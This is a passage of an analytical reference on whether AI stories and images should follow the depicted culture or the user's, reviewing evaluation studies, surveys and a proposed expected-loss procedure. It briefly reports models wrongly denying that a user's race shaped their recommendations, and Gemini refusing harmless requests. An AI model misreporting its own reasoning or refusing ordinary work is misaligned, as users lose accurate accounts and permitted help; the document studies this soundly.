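Offering several settings makes the user the judge. That works for breakfast, because people know which breakfast they had in mind, but it works less well for the wedding. A user in Ohio who sees four versions of Jaipur may pick the one with elephants because it fits a stereotype.

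Kiden and colleagues developed a procedure to use in place of the benchmark. Evaluators write down who they are, agree on a prompt, and record what they expect before seeing any pictures. They then generate at least three pictures, score each one and discuss the results. The researchers tried this on 312 Gemini pictures of eight countries, with small groups that each included a member of the research team. The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning.

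The groups differed greatly in how much their members agreed. Averaged over all the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for Pakistan and 0.42 for Ireland, but 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria, which is about the level of chance. These figures are rough because the groups were small. The Pakistani and Irish groups also consisted of women of similar ages, so their members may have agreed only because they were alike.

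### Yes-or-no rubrics

Workshops can't be repeated for every new model, so some researchers let members of a community set the standard and have software apply it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK and with current or former residents of two south Indian states, Tamil Nadu (9 participants) and Kerala (8). The workshops covered two objects for each community.

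Facilitators presented generated pictures and real photographs, with spoken descriptions for blind participants, and asked whether each could represent the object to the public, and why. The researchers used the answers to write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object, and a picture passes only if it meets all of them. For example, a guide cane must have white sections and a tip, and must not have a curved handle or candy-cane stripes. A mridangam, a south Indian drum, needs a black circular membrane on both heads.

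When researchers applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority view more than 80% of the time. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since the researchers had written the rubrics from the workshop discussions. The participants had disagreed on 33% of the pictures.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 50 new pictures of each object, and Johnson and colleagues compared its verdicts with a researcher's. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the agreement with the researcher that a judge would reach by failing every picture.

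| Object | Researcher passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Agreement if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's overall agreement of 78% to 88% is weak evidence that it judges well, because most of the pictures were bad. A judge that rejected every picture would have matched or beaten GPT-4o on every object except the cane. GPT-4o was also too lenient on five of the six objects.

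GPT-4o judged colour well, agreeing with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white. It judged shape and material badly, agreeing 39% of the time on whether dots formed valid braille and 46% on the material of the drum's skin, which people also find hard to judge from a picture. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a newer model may recognise shapes better. But the labels it had to match would still come from a researcher's reading of the rubric, not directly from the participants.

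Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the saree was close to the participants' rubric. Its rubric for the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a screen for visual feedback.

### Scorers trained on examples

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses examples instead of the list of criteria. The researchers worked with three organisations representing blind and low-vision people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each organisation collected 400 photographs of its members as they wish to be seen and described what mattered in each. The researchers used 100 of these descriptions to generate about 300 pictures, and one lead from the organisation rated them from 1 to 5. They trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-Multimodal,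 to predict the lead's ratings.

On pictures from new prompts, the trained scorers' rankings correlated with the leads' (Kendall's tau) at 0.22 for the Kenyan blind community, 0.35 for Kenyans of short stature and 0.50 for the American group. The same model without training scored about zero. But LLaVAScore, an existing measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34 without any input from the communities, and the trained scorers' advantage over it was not statistically significant. The training clearly taught the model something about the leads' ratings, but it is less clear that it taught enough to justify months of an organisation's work.

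The scorers look more useful as filters. The untrained model let through 95–100% of the pictures that the leads had rated poor, while the trained scorers let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of the good ones. But the scorers may not catch the worst pictures, because they weren't trained on offensive images, such as blind people in blindfolds, which the researchers had screened out to spare the leads.

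A lead's own consistency also limits how closely any scorer could match their ratings. When the Kenyan blind community's lead re-rated some pictures six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (weighted kappa 0.54).

### What people say a model should never depict

A survey can reach far more people than a workshop but can't go into as much detail. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025 for *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026). The countries were France, Germany, Italy, the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Nigeria, Cameroon, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Each had at least 300 respondents except Cameroon, which had 56.

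Respondents picked the three of 19 social identities that mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition was the most common choice, at 48% on average, followed by family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). Answers varied widely between countries. Among Indonesians, 74% chose ethnicity or tribe, while only 12% of Italians did and 60% of Italians chose education. Since religion came ahead of nationality, a test that sorts people only by country leaves out what many of them consider most central to their culture.

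The survey also asked whether generative AI should never represent some aspects of the respondent's culture. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. No country had a majority for yes, and in eight of the 13 countries more people said no than yes. Van Liemt and colleagues call this a "significant global consensus", which is too strong a description.

Their examples included prayers (Nigeria), ancestral libations (Cameroon) and massacres (Indonesia). One German wanted no pictures of people at all, because of fakes. Other answers objected only to how a model might depict something. A Brazilian, for instance, didn't want samba or Carnival shown commercially and out of context. Someone in the United Arab Emirates named the pyramids, which are in Egypt, so a respondent's country doesn't reliably identify the culture they have in mind.

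Van Liemt and colleagues propose two tiers of restricted material. A model would never generate material in the first, such as sacred rituals and certain prayers, and would depict religious artifacts, in the second, only when it could do so very accurately. They also suggest varying how likely the model is to refuse by the user's region. The model could then refuse to write a grandmother's prayer for a novelist in Lagos but write it for a user in Ohio, even though 45% of Nigerian respondents said nothing was off limits. In that case, the rule would mostly restrict members of the culture it was meant to protect.

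The survey asked whether a model that is unsure how to depict something should add a disclaimer, offer several versions or decline. The answers would help test the breakfast suggestion, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Accurate or preferred?

In the Pakistani workshop, one participant asked whether the group wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles. Another said that ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, "but we want to have stray cats". They disagreed about the purpose of a picture of a Pakistani street, not about what the street looks like.

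Braille notetakers raise the same problem. Many have a QWERTY keyboard, but the blind participants in Britain preferred pictures of notetakers with a braille keyboard. Those pictures emphasize touch and support the participants' campaign for public spending on accessible technology. The finished rubric accepts either keyboard, so on this point it measures accuracy and not the participants' preference.

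The Kenyan lead could give a high rating to a picture of a blind pupil with both hands on a device, in a Kenyan classroom alongside sighted classmates, even if the device was badly drawn. Under the British rubric, the same picture would fail if it had one invalid braille cell. The British rubric would suit an equipment catalogue, and the Kenyan standard would suit a campaign to get blind children into school. But pictures chosen for that campaign could mislead somebody who asks what Kenyan classrooms are usually like.

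Stereotypes do not always offend the people they depict. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland, which would have ranked the country worst on a simple count. But they found none of them demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to tourists. The Ugandan evaluators found 60% of theirs demeaning, partly because Gemini drew rural poverty even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

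### At home and abroad

Gemini's pictures of Irish families kept including pints of Guinness. The Irish group laughed, but members who lived abroad minded more than those in Ireland, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced as foreigners. In Ireland, people are less likely to assume that someone drinks just because they are Irish.

In the Nigerian group, by contrast, two men living abroad rated one picture of "a person in Nigeria" 4 and 5 out of 5 for satisfaction, while the only evaluator still living in Nigeria rated it 2 and called it demeaning. She was also the only woman, so we can't tell whether the difference came from where she lived or from her sex. Both cases involve too few people to show whether emigrants are generally stricter or more lenient.

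Emigrants may also remember a country that has changed. A Pakistani participant complained that one picture looked like the 1970s, and an Indian participant, whose mother had covered her head, said that village women in Punjab no longer do. Grandparents in Ohio who left Jaipur decades ago might approve a portrayal of a wedding that their great-nieces in Jaipur would find quaint. This matters for recruitment because emigrants who live near a developer's offices are easier to find than evaluators abroad. Kiden and colleagues all work at British universities and recruited people they could easily reach.

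### Majorities and minorities

A participant from Kashmir told Qadri and colleagues that what passes for diversity elsewhere "might actually be monotony in my area". When the participant asked for a picture of a Kashmiri woman, the model drew women in hijabs. That might add variety to pictures of India as a whole, where Muslims are a minority, but most people in Kashmir are Muslim. The participant also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women from Kashmir's non-Muslim minorities.

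Majorities may also know too little to judge. In the Pakistani workshop, one person described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, in the north, with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. A panel from the big cities might well reject a picture of the egg contest. In the Swiss group, two French-speaking evaluators gave 5 and 4 for coherence to a Gemini picture of a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen. The only German speaker was right to give it 1, but a majority vote would have passed the picture.

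A panel that matches a country's population can still leave a group out. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognisable picture of Rohingya people. A small panel chosen to represent Myanmar might include no Rohingya, and then nobody on it would notice that the pictures were wrong.

### What happens to the disagreement

| Method | Who judges | What happens when they disagree |
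|---|---|---|
| Thick evaluation (Qadri and colleagues) | A workshop group | Participants talk it through, and the researchers report what remains |
| Community procedure (Kiden and colleagues) | A few people from one country | The researchers publish the spread of scores and the evaluators' backgrounds |
| Rubrics (Johnson and colleagues) | Workshop participants, through the researchers | The researchers drop contested criteria |
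| Community Scorers | An organisation's lead | Members negotiate before the lead rates anything |
| Survey (van Liemt and colleagues) | National samples | The researchers report percentages for each country |

Dropping criteria that people disagree about can leave a minority out of the standard. The blind participants disagreed about canes with red reflective tape, so the rubric doesn't mention the tape, which often signals that the cane's user is deafblind. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only what people agree on risks repeating the dominant view.

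More consultation went into the scorers. The Kenyan organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners, held a workshop with 16 people and then consulted more than 50 over three months. Its lead therefore had a mandate that an anonymous rater lacks. But the scorer is trained only on the lead's ratings, so anyone who uses it later can't tell what the members argued about or whose views lost out.

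Some of these disputes have an answer, and someone who knows can settle them. The lederhosen, for example, were Bavarian. The dispute about stray cats has no such answer, and averaging the scores would produce a view that nobody holds. One Pakistani participant, who was tired of seeing only traditional dress, suggested that one picture in every four could show a woman in modern clothes. That works for a set of pictures, but a model writing a single story about Meera has to choose. The story's evaluators could at least report how readers split. A developer would learn more from "Nine of twelve readers from Jaipur found the wedding believable, and the three who didn't were all under 25" than from an average of 3.8.

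## What are the arguments for each default?

Readers from Jaipur can judge whether a wedding story is believable, but whether a user in Ohio should have received that story or one with more familiar details depends on what a model's developer owes to users and to the people depicted. The dispute is about requests that leave this choice open. If the user asks for the wedding to take place in Ohio, the model should move it there.

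### Misinformation and misdescription

The simplest argument for following the depicted culture concerns what the user will come to believe:

1. A user who asks for a wedding in Jaipur is asking about Jaipur.
2. The user usually can't tell which details are true of Jaipur.
3. People form beliefs about places from stories as well as from factual answers.
4. So if the details come from somewhere else, the user will probably end up with false beliefs about Jaipur.

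The concern about misleading the user seems right for the content of a story set in Rajasthan. It doesn't apply to spelling or Fahrenheit, which hardly anyone would take as facts about the place. It also doesn't apply when the user knowingly gives up accuracy. For example, a limo in a Jaipur wedding story won't mislead someone who wants something silly for a cousin's birthday and doesn't care how people marry there.

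Another argument doesn't depend on the user's interests at all:

1. People have a claim that others not misdescribe them.
2. A story that gives Meera a maid of honor, or an elephant, misdescribes people in Jaipur.
3. The user can't waive a claim that belongs to somebody else.
4. So the model should describe Jaipur accurately even for users who don't care.

The first premise is convincing for real individuals, but Meera doesn't exist. The claim would have to belong to people in Jaipur as a group, and they disagree about how they want others to see them. If effects matter most, as Alcoff holds, one odd portrayal of a fictional wedding wrongs almost no one. The argument also doesn't establish that the rendering must be on Jaipur's own terms, since an outsider's account can be accurate.

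### One model, many readers

Both arguments are stronger when the same mistake reaches many people. A novelist's error appears in one book among thousands, but a model makes similar choices for a vast number of users. If that repetition changes what readers expect and how people write, developers have more reason than any single author to take details from the depicted culture.

The best evidence that repetition has such effects comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o offered 36 of the Indians and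 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept with one key.

| Measure | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Share of suggestions accepted per task | 25% | 19% |
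| Tasks in which the writer altered a suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

Americans and Indians both saved about a third of their time, and the difference between their savings was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans gained more, because each accepted suggestion added more to Americans' writing speed. They also argue that the suggestions suited Indians less well, since Indians altered them more often. That evidence is weak because the test of the four-point gap in how often each group altered suggestions treated 100 resamples of the same essays as if they were independent data, and each group's estimates varied by four or five points between resamples.

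The evidence about style is better. The average similarity in meaning between the Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had changed, the researchers compared each group's writing with suggestions to the other group's writing without them. The Indians' writing moved toward the Americans' unassisted writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' moved toward the Indians' by 0.12.

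A simple classifier's accuracy at telling the two nationalities apart also fell, from 90.6% to 83.5% on all the texts and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails alone. Since emails about leave rarely mention biryani or Diwali, the suggestions must have changed more than the choice of subject. The suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

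The essays written with suggestions had less specific cultural detail. One Indian participant without suggestions described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Lakshmi, earthen lamps and four days of firecrackers. Another, with suggestions, still mentioned lamps and fireworks but added family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". A writer without suggestions described biryani made in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, whereas the assisted version described its "rich flavors and spices".

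The suggestions may also have changed what people chose to write about, though the numbers are small. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi. None of the essays Indians wrote without suggestions were about sushi, but three of those written with suggestions were. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about it hardly changed (3 of 24 without suggestions, 5 of 36 with them).

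Indians' writing may have shifted more simply because they accepted more of the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to adjust for this because they consider greater reliance on AI a cultural difference in itself. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what such tools do in practice, but it leaves open whether each suggestion influenced Indians more than Americans.

This experiment only partly supports the scale argument. The Indian participants were writing about their own lives, so the depicted culture and the user's culture were the same. The results count against defaulting to the model's home culture, but they can't show whether a user in Ohio should get Jaipur's details or Ohio's. The suggestions also made writing more uniform within both the Indian and American groups. A model that put a late baraat and kachoris into every Jaipur wedding would follow the depicted culture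 and still make its stories monotonous, so the scale argument supports variety as much as accuracy.

### Comprehension, purpose and use

The usual argument for following the user is that readers misunderstand unfamiliar customs, so the model should use customs they know. Steffensen (1981), in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*, explains how this happens in the experiment with letters about an Indian and an American wedding. The Indian letter mentions that "the marriage was arranged only a month ago". An Indian reader recognises an arranged marriage. An American who misses the clues will probably think of an American wedding, perhaps one that the couple planned in a hurry, and may then forget or distort whatever doesn't fit.

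Steffensen suggests that readers can misread a whole novel this way. British readers of Kingsley Amis's *Lucky Jim* find a story about class, while American readers find one about a young lecturer trying to get a permanent job. The Americans miss signals such as a flat northern accent or a professor who plays the recorder. This example is an observation, not an experiment, but it shows that users can't always ask for the explanation they need, because someone satisfied with a wrong reading doesn't know that anything is missing.

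The premises are sound, but they support explaining unfamiliar details better than replacing them. Steffensen thinks a letter written for a foreign reader would have needed a lot of explanation. Replacing the baraat with cars from Ohio makes the story easier to follow, but it also changes what the story is about.

Another argument is that users have the right to decide what a text is for. On this view, most people want a story that suits their own readers, so the model should write for those readers unless told otherwise. Users do have that right, but it supports giving them controls more than it supports any particular default, because a user who says nothing hasn't exercised it. A user who names Jaipur has also given some evidence of wanting a story that reflects Jaipur. And the people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell the model what they wanted, because it only offered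 to finish their sentences.

The case for defaulting to the user's terms is strongest for practical tasks. People need answers they can act on, and what they can do depends on local shops, laws and measures. A cook in Ohio, for instance, may need a substitute for an ingredient that no nearby shop sells. But "local" means where the person will act, which may not be where they come from. If the cook is flying to Jaipur next week, they need India's emergency number.

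The last argument is that insisting on difference produces exoticism. Much of life in Jaipur resembles life in Ohio, but a model told to make a story Indian will emphasise whatever doesn't, so familiar details may give a truer picture. This danger is real, as the 17 broken pots showed. But the model in the Agarwal experiment wrote about the biryani's rich flavours and spices without being told to emphasise difference. That description was vague as well as exotic, and the remedy was to mention the lemon pickle, an ordinary detail that a person who eats the dish would include. Exoticism misrepresents the culture, so the risk of it is not much of a reason to stop trying to depict that culture accurately.

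### Guessing who the user is

Another objection to any policy of following the user is that the model often has to guess the user's culture, and the guess can itself be a stereotype. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested this with American racial groups in *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024). They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, some only hinted at it through dialect or through organisations and interests associated with a group, and others gave no sign of it. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

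All seven models the researchers tested responded to hints about a user's race as well as to statements of it, though dialect alone had little effect. The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced their recommendations. When GPT-4o had no information about race, the neighbourhoods it recommended averaged 12.5% Black residents. For Black users, the average was 35.6% when the model acknowledged that race had influenced it, and still 15.9% when it wrongly denied this.

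Ignoring identity didn't treat everyone alike either. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, but other users had to disclose theirs to get recommendations that matched their group equally well. Kantharuban and colleagues describe "two imperfect options": acting on a guess about identity, which can amount to discrimination, or ignoring identity, which best serves people who already fit the defaults. They recommend that models disclose when identity has affected an answer and let users control it. The study used models from 2024 and covers race within one country, but guessing a user's nationality poses the same problem.

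A correct guess may not help much. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, took 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey and had seven models predict each person's answers to 55 questions. In one condition, the model received a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. The researchers measured how often this pulled a person toward the middle of their group:

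H = (1/N) Σ_u 1{d(m_u, c_g) < d(h_u, c_g)}

Here h_u is a person's real answers, m_u is the model's predictions for that person, c_g is the median answers of the person's group, and d is the distance between two sets of answers. The part in braces is 1 if the model's predictions are closer to the group's median than the person's real answers are. H is the share of the N people for whom this happens. If the answers of another randomly chosen group member replace the model's predictions, H is about 50%.

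When given a profile, GPT-5.1 made predictions that correlated slightly better with people's real answers (0.613, up from 0.584 with no information), but H was 80.8%. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. Some of it is unavoidable, because the best guess about a person known only by group is near the middle of the group. A forecaster who predicted the median answers for everyone would have an H of nearly 100% without any prejudice. The harm comes when a model treats its guess as knowledge of the person and writes accordingly.

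Replacing the profile with a conversation that revealed the same facts gradually reduced GPT-5.1's H to 32.4%. The correlation also fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, lower than with no information at all. So the conversation reduced the pull toward the group without improving the model's picture of the individual. Most of these conversations were artificial, but three of four models showed a similar reduction in a check with 80 real ones.

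Naming the culture doesn't remove the difficulty. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that for 19–29% of countries and territories, doing so either didn't bring GPT models' survey answers closer to people's or moved them further away. The form of the instruction also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports marked differences between telling a model who the user is, giving it a persona and asking it to forecast a group's answers.

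Users with two cultures make the guess even harder. The user in Ohio with grandparents in Jaipur might have an Indian name, American spelling and a Midwestern phone number, but neither her name nor her phone number shows which customs she already knows. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models linked names to cultures too readily, especially those of Korea, India and Russia.

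Such people may also speak differently depending on who they are with. In *I, Robot?* (2025), the author, who speaks Argentine Spanish, Spanglish and English, describes using a communication aid with a language model trained on the author's own words. When the author met two former classmates after more than ten years, the model suggested fitting Argentine slang, such as "che boludo". At other times it exaggerated or distorted the author's identity, and it contributed only 1.7% of what the author said on the day of the meeting. One person's experience can't show how well such tools work in general, but it shows why a permanent "Argentine" or "American" setting would suit this user poorly.

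### Asking, offering and disclosing

A model could avoid relying on a single default by asking the user, offering several versions, or writing one version and stating what it assumed.

Asking the user works well when one fact settles the matter, such as which country's emergency number they need. A story could require questions about religion, money, community and how much to explain, and a user in Ohio may not know how to answer the one about community. Agarwal and colleagues recommend some deliberate friction, such as asking users for writing samples or a personal profile. Samples suit a writing assistant because they show how the user writes. A profile takes less effort to provide but could lead the model to write for the user's group again instead of the individual.

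Offering several versions avoids asking the user questions, but the versions take longer to read. Someone still has to decide which ones to include, and the user may still pick the one with the elephants. This option is best for short answers and pictures, which people can compare quickly.

Stating the assumption is the easiest option. After the story, the model could add, "I made the families Hindu and fairly well off, and explained the customs for readers who don't know them." A user who wanted a Muslim wedding would then know what to change. But many users will probably leave the default as it is, and a ten-word writing suggestion has no room for a note. Readers can check from the story whether the families are Hindu, which makes such a note easier to trust than the denials that Kantharuban and colleagues recorded, since a user can't check whether race influenced a recommendation. Notes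 should therefore describe what the model wrote and leave out its reasons.

### Is there a neutral default?

All three options still leave something to assume, such as which questions to ask. A developer might hope to fill these gaps neutrally. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that this is impossible:

1. To call something biased is to say that it departs from a standard.
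2. When a system makes decisions, such as whom to hire, a law or a benchmark can supply the standard from outside.
3. In the general use of a language model, nothing supplies one.
4. So instead of measuring a model's distance from neutral, critics should ask what position its text comes from.

Murray-Rust and colleagues take from feminist philosophy the idea of positionality, that what people know depends partly on their place in society. They reject the idea, which they attribute to the companies selling models, that models speak from nowhere. They also reject another scholar's suggestion that models might offer a view from everywhere. They call a model's view "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address" because, however much human writing the model draws on, particular people collected that writing, filtered it and rated the model's answers.

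That position builds up in layers, from the training text through tuning and the product's hidden instructions to the conversation itself. At each layer, the makers' own positions, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results can differ. For example, a filter meant to remove harmful material from C4, a large collection of web text, also removed African-American English and writing about LGBTQ people.

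The third premise is too strong for some of the cases here. The request itself often sets a standard, since 911 is the wrong emergency number for someone in Lyon whatever one's position. Agarwal and colleagues also constructed a standard by having Indians write without suggestions, but that standard depends on who took part. Their Indian participants were all on an English-language work platform, 72% were men and 85% had a degree. "More Western than Indian writing" is therefore short for "more Western than these people's writing", and Murray-Rust and colleagues object to this kind of omission.

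The argument that no default is neutral doesn't rank the defaults, and some may be much worse than others. It does mean that a developer can no longer defend American details as what a model produces when nobody has made a choice. It also suggests that developers have a duty to put their choice in writing. If a developer published the rule "For questions in English that name no country, we assume American law," a user in Madurai could object to it. Outsiders could also test whether the model follows the rule, which matters because, as the paper notes, models often fail to follow their developers' published principles.

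Murray-Rust and colleagues consider the objection that a model can't answer for a position as a person can. They reply that they are describing how people treat a model's words, without claiming that the model is really a speaker. That defends their description, but owning a position requires somebody who can answer for it, which in practice has to be the developer or a company that builds a product on the model.

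### Reversing the request

One way to test these arguments is to swap the cultures. Suppose a user in Surabaya, Indonesia, asks for a story about a wedding in Youngstown. If the model followed the user's culture, the bride and groom might stand on a decorated stage while several hundred guests queued to shake their hands, as at many Indonesian weddings. Most people in Youngstown would call that a mistake. To be consistent, they should also call it a mistake to include a maid of honor in a story about a wedding in Surabaya, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way.

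The argument from misinformation still applies when the roles are reversed, since the Indonesian user is also asking about a place and may also believe what the story contains. The arguments from the user's purpose and from practical use still apply too. So does the argument from comprehension, because the experiment with the wedding letters found the same difficulties in both directions. One Indian participant who was asked to reproduce the American letter began by describing it instead, reporting that "Janet is writing the letter to her friend". But the amount of explanation needed may differ. Someone in Surabaya has probably seen American weddings in films and may need less help with bridesmaids than a reader in Youngstown needs with the queue, though those films won't have explained the cookie table.

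Americans can also object to false pictures of themselves, so the claim against misdescription still applies to them in principle, but its weight depends on power. A reader who gets a strange idea of American weddings will come across plenty of other depictions, many by Americans, while a reader in Youngstown may never read another story set in Surabaya. Unequal power is therefore a reason to check the depiction of the Indonesian wedding more carefully, but it doesn't justify carelessness with the American one.

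The scale argument depends most on power, because repeated errors do more damage when they add to an influence that is already strong. Venuti objects to fluent English for the same reason. Even so, the argument applies to every nationality. If most of the world wrote with a model whose home culture was Indonesian, Americans could make the same complaint.

A rule against inferring anything about users could place most of its burden on one group, even if it were worded the same for everyone. Americans would lose little because the usual default already suits them, while users in Surabaya would have to explain themselves more often.

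Models currently fail a related test of symmetry. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested them on situations where a personal preference conflicts with a local custom. For example, a guest at a meal in India wants to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Across the models, responses more often allowed the preference in Western, other English-speaking and Latin American settings, and more often favoured the custom in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa.

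Some of this difference could be justified, because societies vary in how strictly they enforce their customs. But when Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries about such situations, participants agreed least about their own culture. That makes it doubtful that customs in Asia are as fixed as the models' answers imply. A model may advise an American guest in Surabaya to follow a custom that local people would happily waive, or tell an Indonesian guest in Youngstown that it's fine to ignore one that the hosts take seriously.

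## How could a model decide in a particular case?

None of the arguments for a default covers every request, so a model has to choose case by case. The procedure below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

1. **Read the purpose.** Work out what the user will do with the text, who else will read it and where anyone will act on it. Skopos theory asks much the same of a translator.
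2. **Decide the four layers separately.** Content follows the depicted culture, while glosses and conventions follow the user or the user's intended readers. Stance follows whoever is speaking in the text. A narrator from Jaipur should sound at home there, but a model giving advice in its own voice should not write "we Indians".
3. **Choose how to respond.** The model can answer, answer and state an assumption, or ask. The choice depends on how likely its guess about the user is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

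If a request depicts no culture, as with a question about the emergency number, the content follows the place where the user will act.

The rule in the second step is a default that works for most stories and descriptions. It fails when users will act on the content, when readers can't take in the explanations they need, or when one detail belongs to two layers.

### A rule that ignored the setting

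A rule about content has to depend on what the request depicts. Google's Gemini app failed to account for this in February 2024, soon after Google added the ability to make pictures of people. According to the company's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini's users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity.

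But Gemini also showed a range of people when the request specified a setting. Gizmodo (2024) mentions images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also begun refusing some harmless requests. Within three weeks of the launch, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. In a note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised updated product guidelines and better testing (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

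Google's intended policy was close to the starting rule. According to Raghavan, people who ask for someone in a particular cultural or historical context should get an accurate picture. A dog walker in no particular place could be anyone, so showing a range of people is a reasonable guess, but it isn't for a German soldier in 1943. The post doesn't explain how the tuning worked, so outsiders can't tell whether Google left out the exception for specific contexts or the model failed to learn it.

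Always drawing the majority group would be just as bad a rule, because an accurate picture of a medieval port, for example, might need people from several continents.

### What a wrong guess costs

For the third step, the model can compare the expected loss of each possible response:

L(a) = Σ_B P(B | X) · ℓ(a, B)

Here X is the conversation, B is a possible background for the user, a is a response, and ℓ(a, B) is the loss if a user with that background gets that response. The model multiplies each loss by the probability of that background, adds the results and picks the response with the lowest total. With the same probabilities, CAPRI's formula gives Celsius nine times in ten to a user who is French with probability 0.9. Minimising the expected loss gives that user Celsius every time, if both mistakes are equally bad.

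Asking a question has its own expected loss:

L(ask) = c + Σ_B P(B | X) · min_a ℓ(a, B)

L(ask) is the sum of two losses. The first, c, comes from the question itself and includes the delay and annoyance it causes. The second is the loss that remains once the model knows the user's background and gives the best response for it. The model should ask only if L(ask) is lower than the loss from every other response.

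Suppose someone asks in English, "What is the emergency number?", and nothing else in the conversation suggests where they are. The probabilities and losses in this example are invented. A wrong number given without a country has a loss of 100. If the answer names the countries it covers but leaves out the user's, the loss is only 30, because the user can see that it doesn't apply. Delaying the answer to ask a clarifying question has a loss of 10, making the user read a short list has a loss of 3, and making them read a country's name has a loss of 1.

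| Response | US or Canada (0.50) | India, UK or Ireland (0.35) | Elsewhere (0.15) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "911" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| "112" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 65 |
| "In the US and Canada, 911" | 1 | 30 | 30 | 15.5 |
| A list giving 911 and 112, with their countries | 3 | 3 | 30 | 7.05 |
| "Which country are you in?" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The list has the lowest expected loss, at 0.50 × 3 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 30 = 7.05. Asking would be better than the list only if more than about 26% of users were elsewhere.

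If the user has mentioned waiting at a bus stand in Madurai, the probabilities might become 0.95 for India, 0.03 for the United States or Canada and 0.02 for elsewhere. The expected loss is then 5 for a bare "112", 3.54 for the list and 2.45 for "In India, 112". Adding "In India" roughly halves the loss of the bare number because the one user in twenty who is somewhere else can see that the number is for India.

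### Who bears the mistakes

Minimising the average loss favours people from large countries. With the list, a user in New Zealand has a loss of 30, while an American has a loss of 3. If the developer wanted to minimise the largest loss, the model would ask, and everyone would lose 10. The developer can't choose between these aims by arithmetic. Limiting the worst loss seems right for emergency numbers, but it would be excessive for the temperature at a wedding.

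The model can often avoid this choice by answering first and then asking. If the model ends its list with "If you're somewhere else, which country are you in?", users elsewhere lose 13 (3 for reading and 10 for the delay) instead of 30. The expected loss falls to 4.5, lower than for either the list or the question alone.

Which facts about the user matter also depends on the request. The right emergency number depends on where the user is now, and how to explain "baraat" depends on which customs they already know.

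The losses are harder to set than the probabilities. A limo at a Jaipur wedding may be no loss to the user, while people in Jaipur object to it. If the developer counts only the user's loss, the formula leaves those people out. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give them, and precise-looking numbers can hide that decision.

### Six cases

The table applies the procedure to six requests from a user in Ohio. It leaves out conventions (spelling and units) because they match the intended readers' usage in all six.

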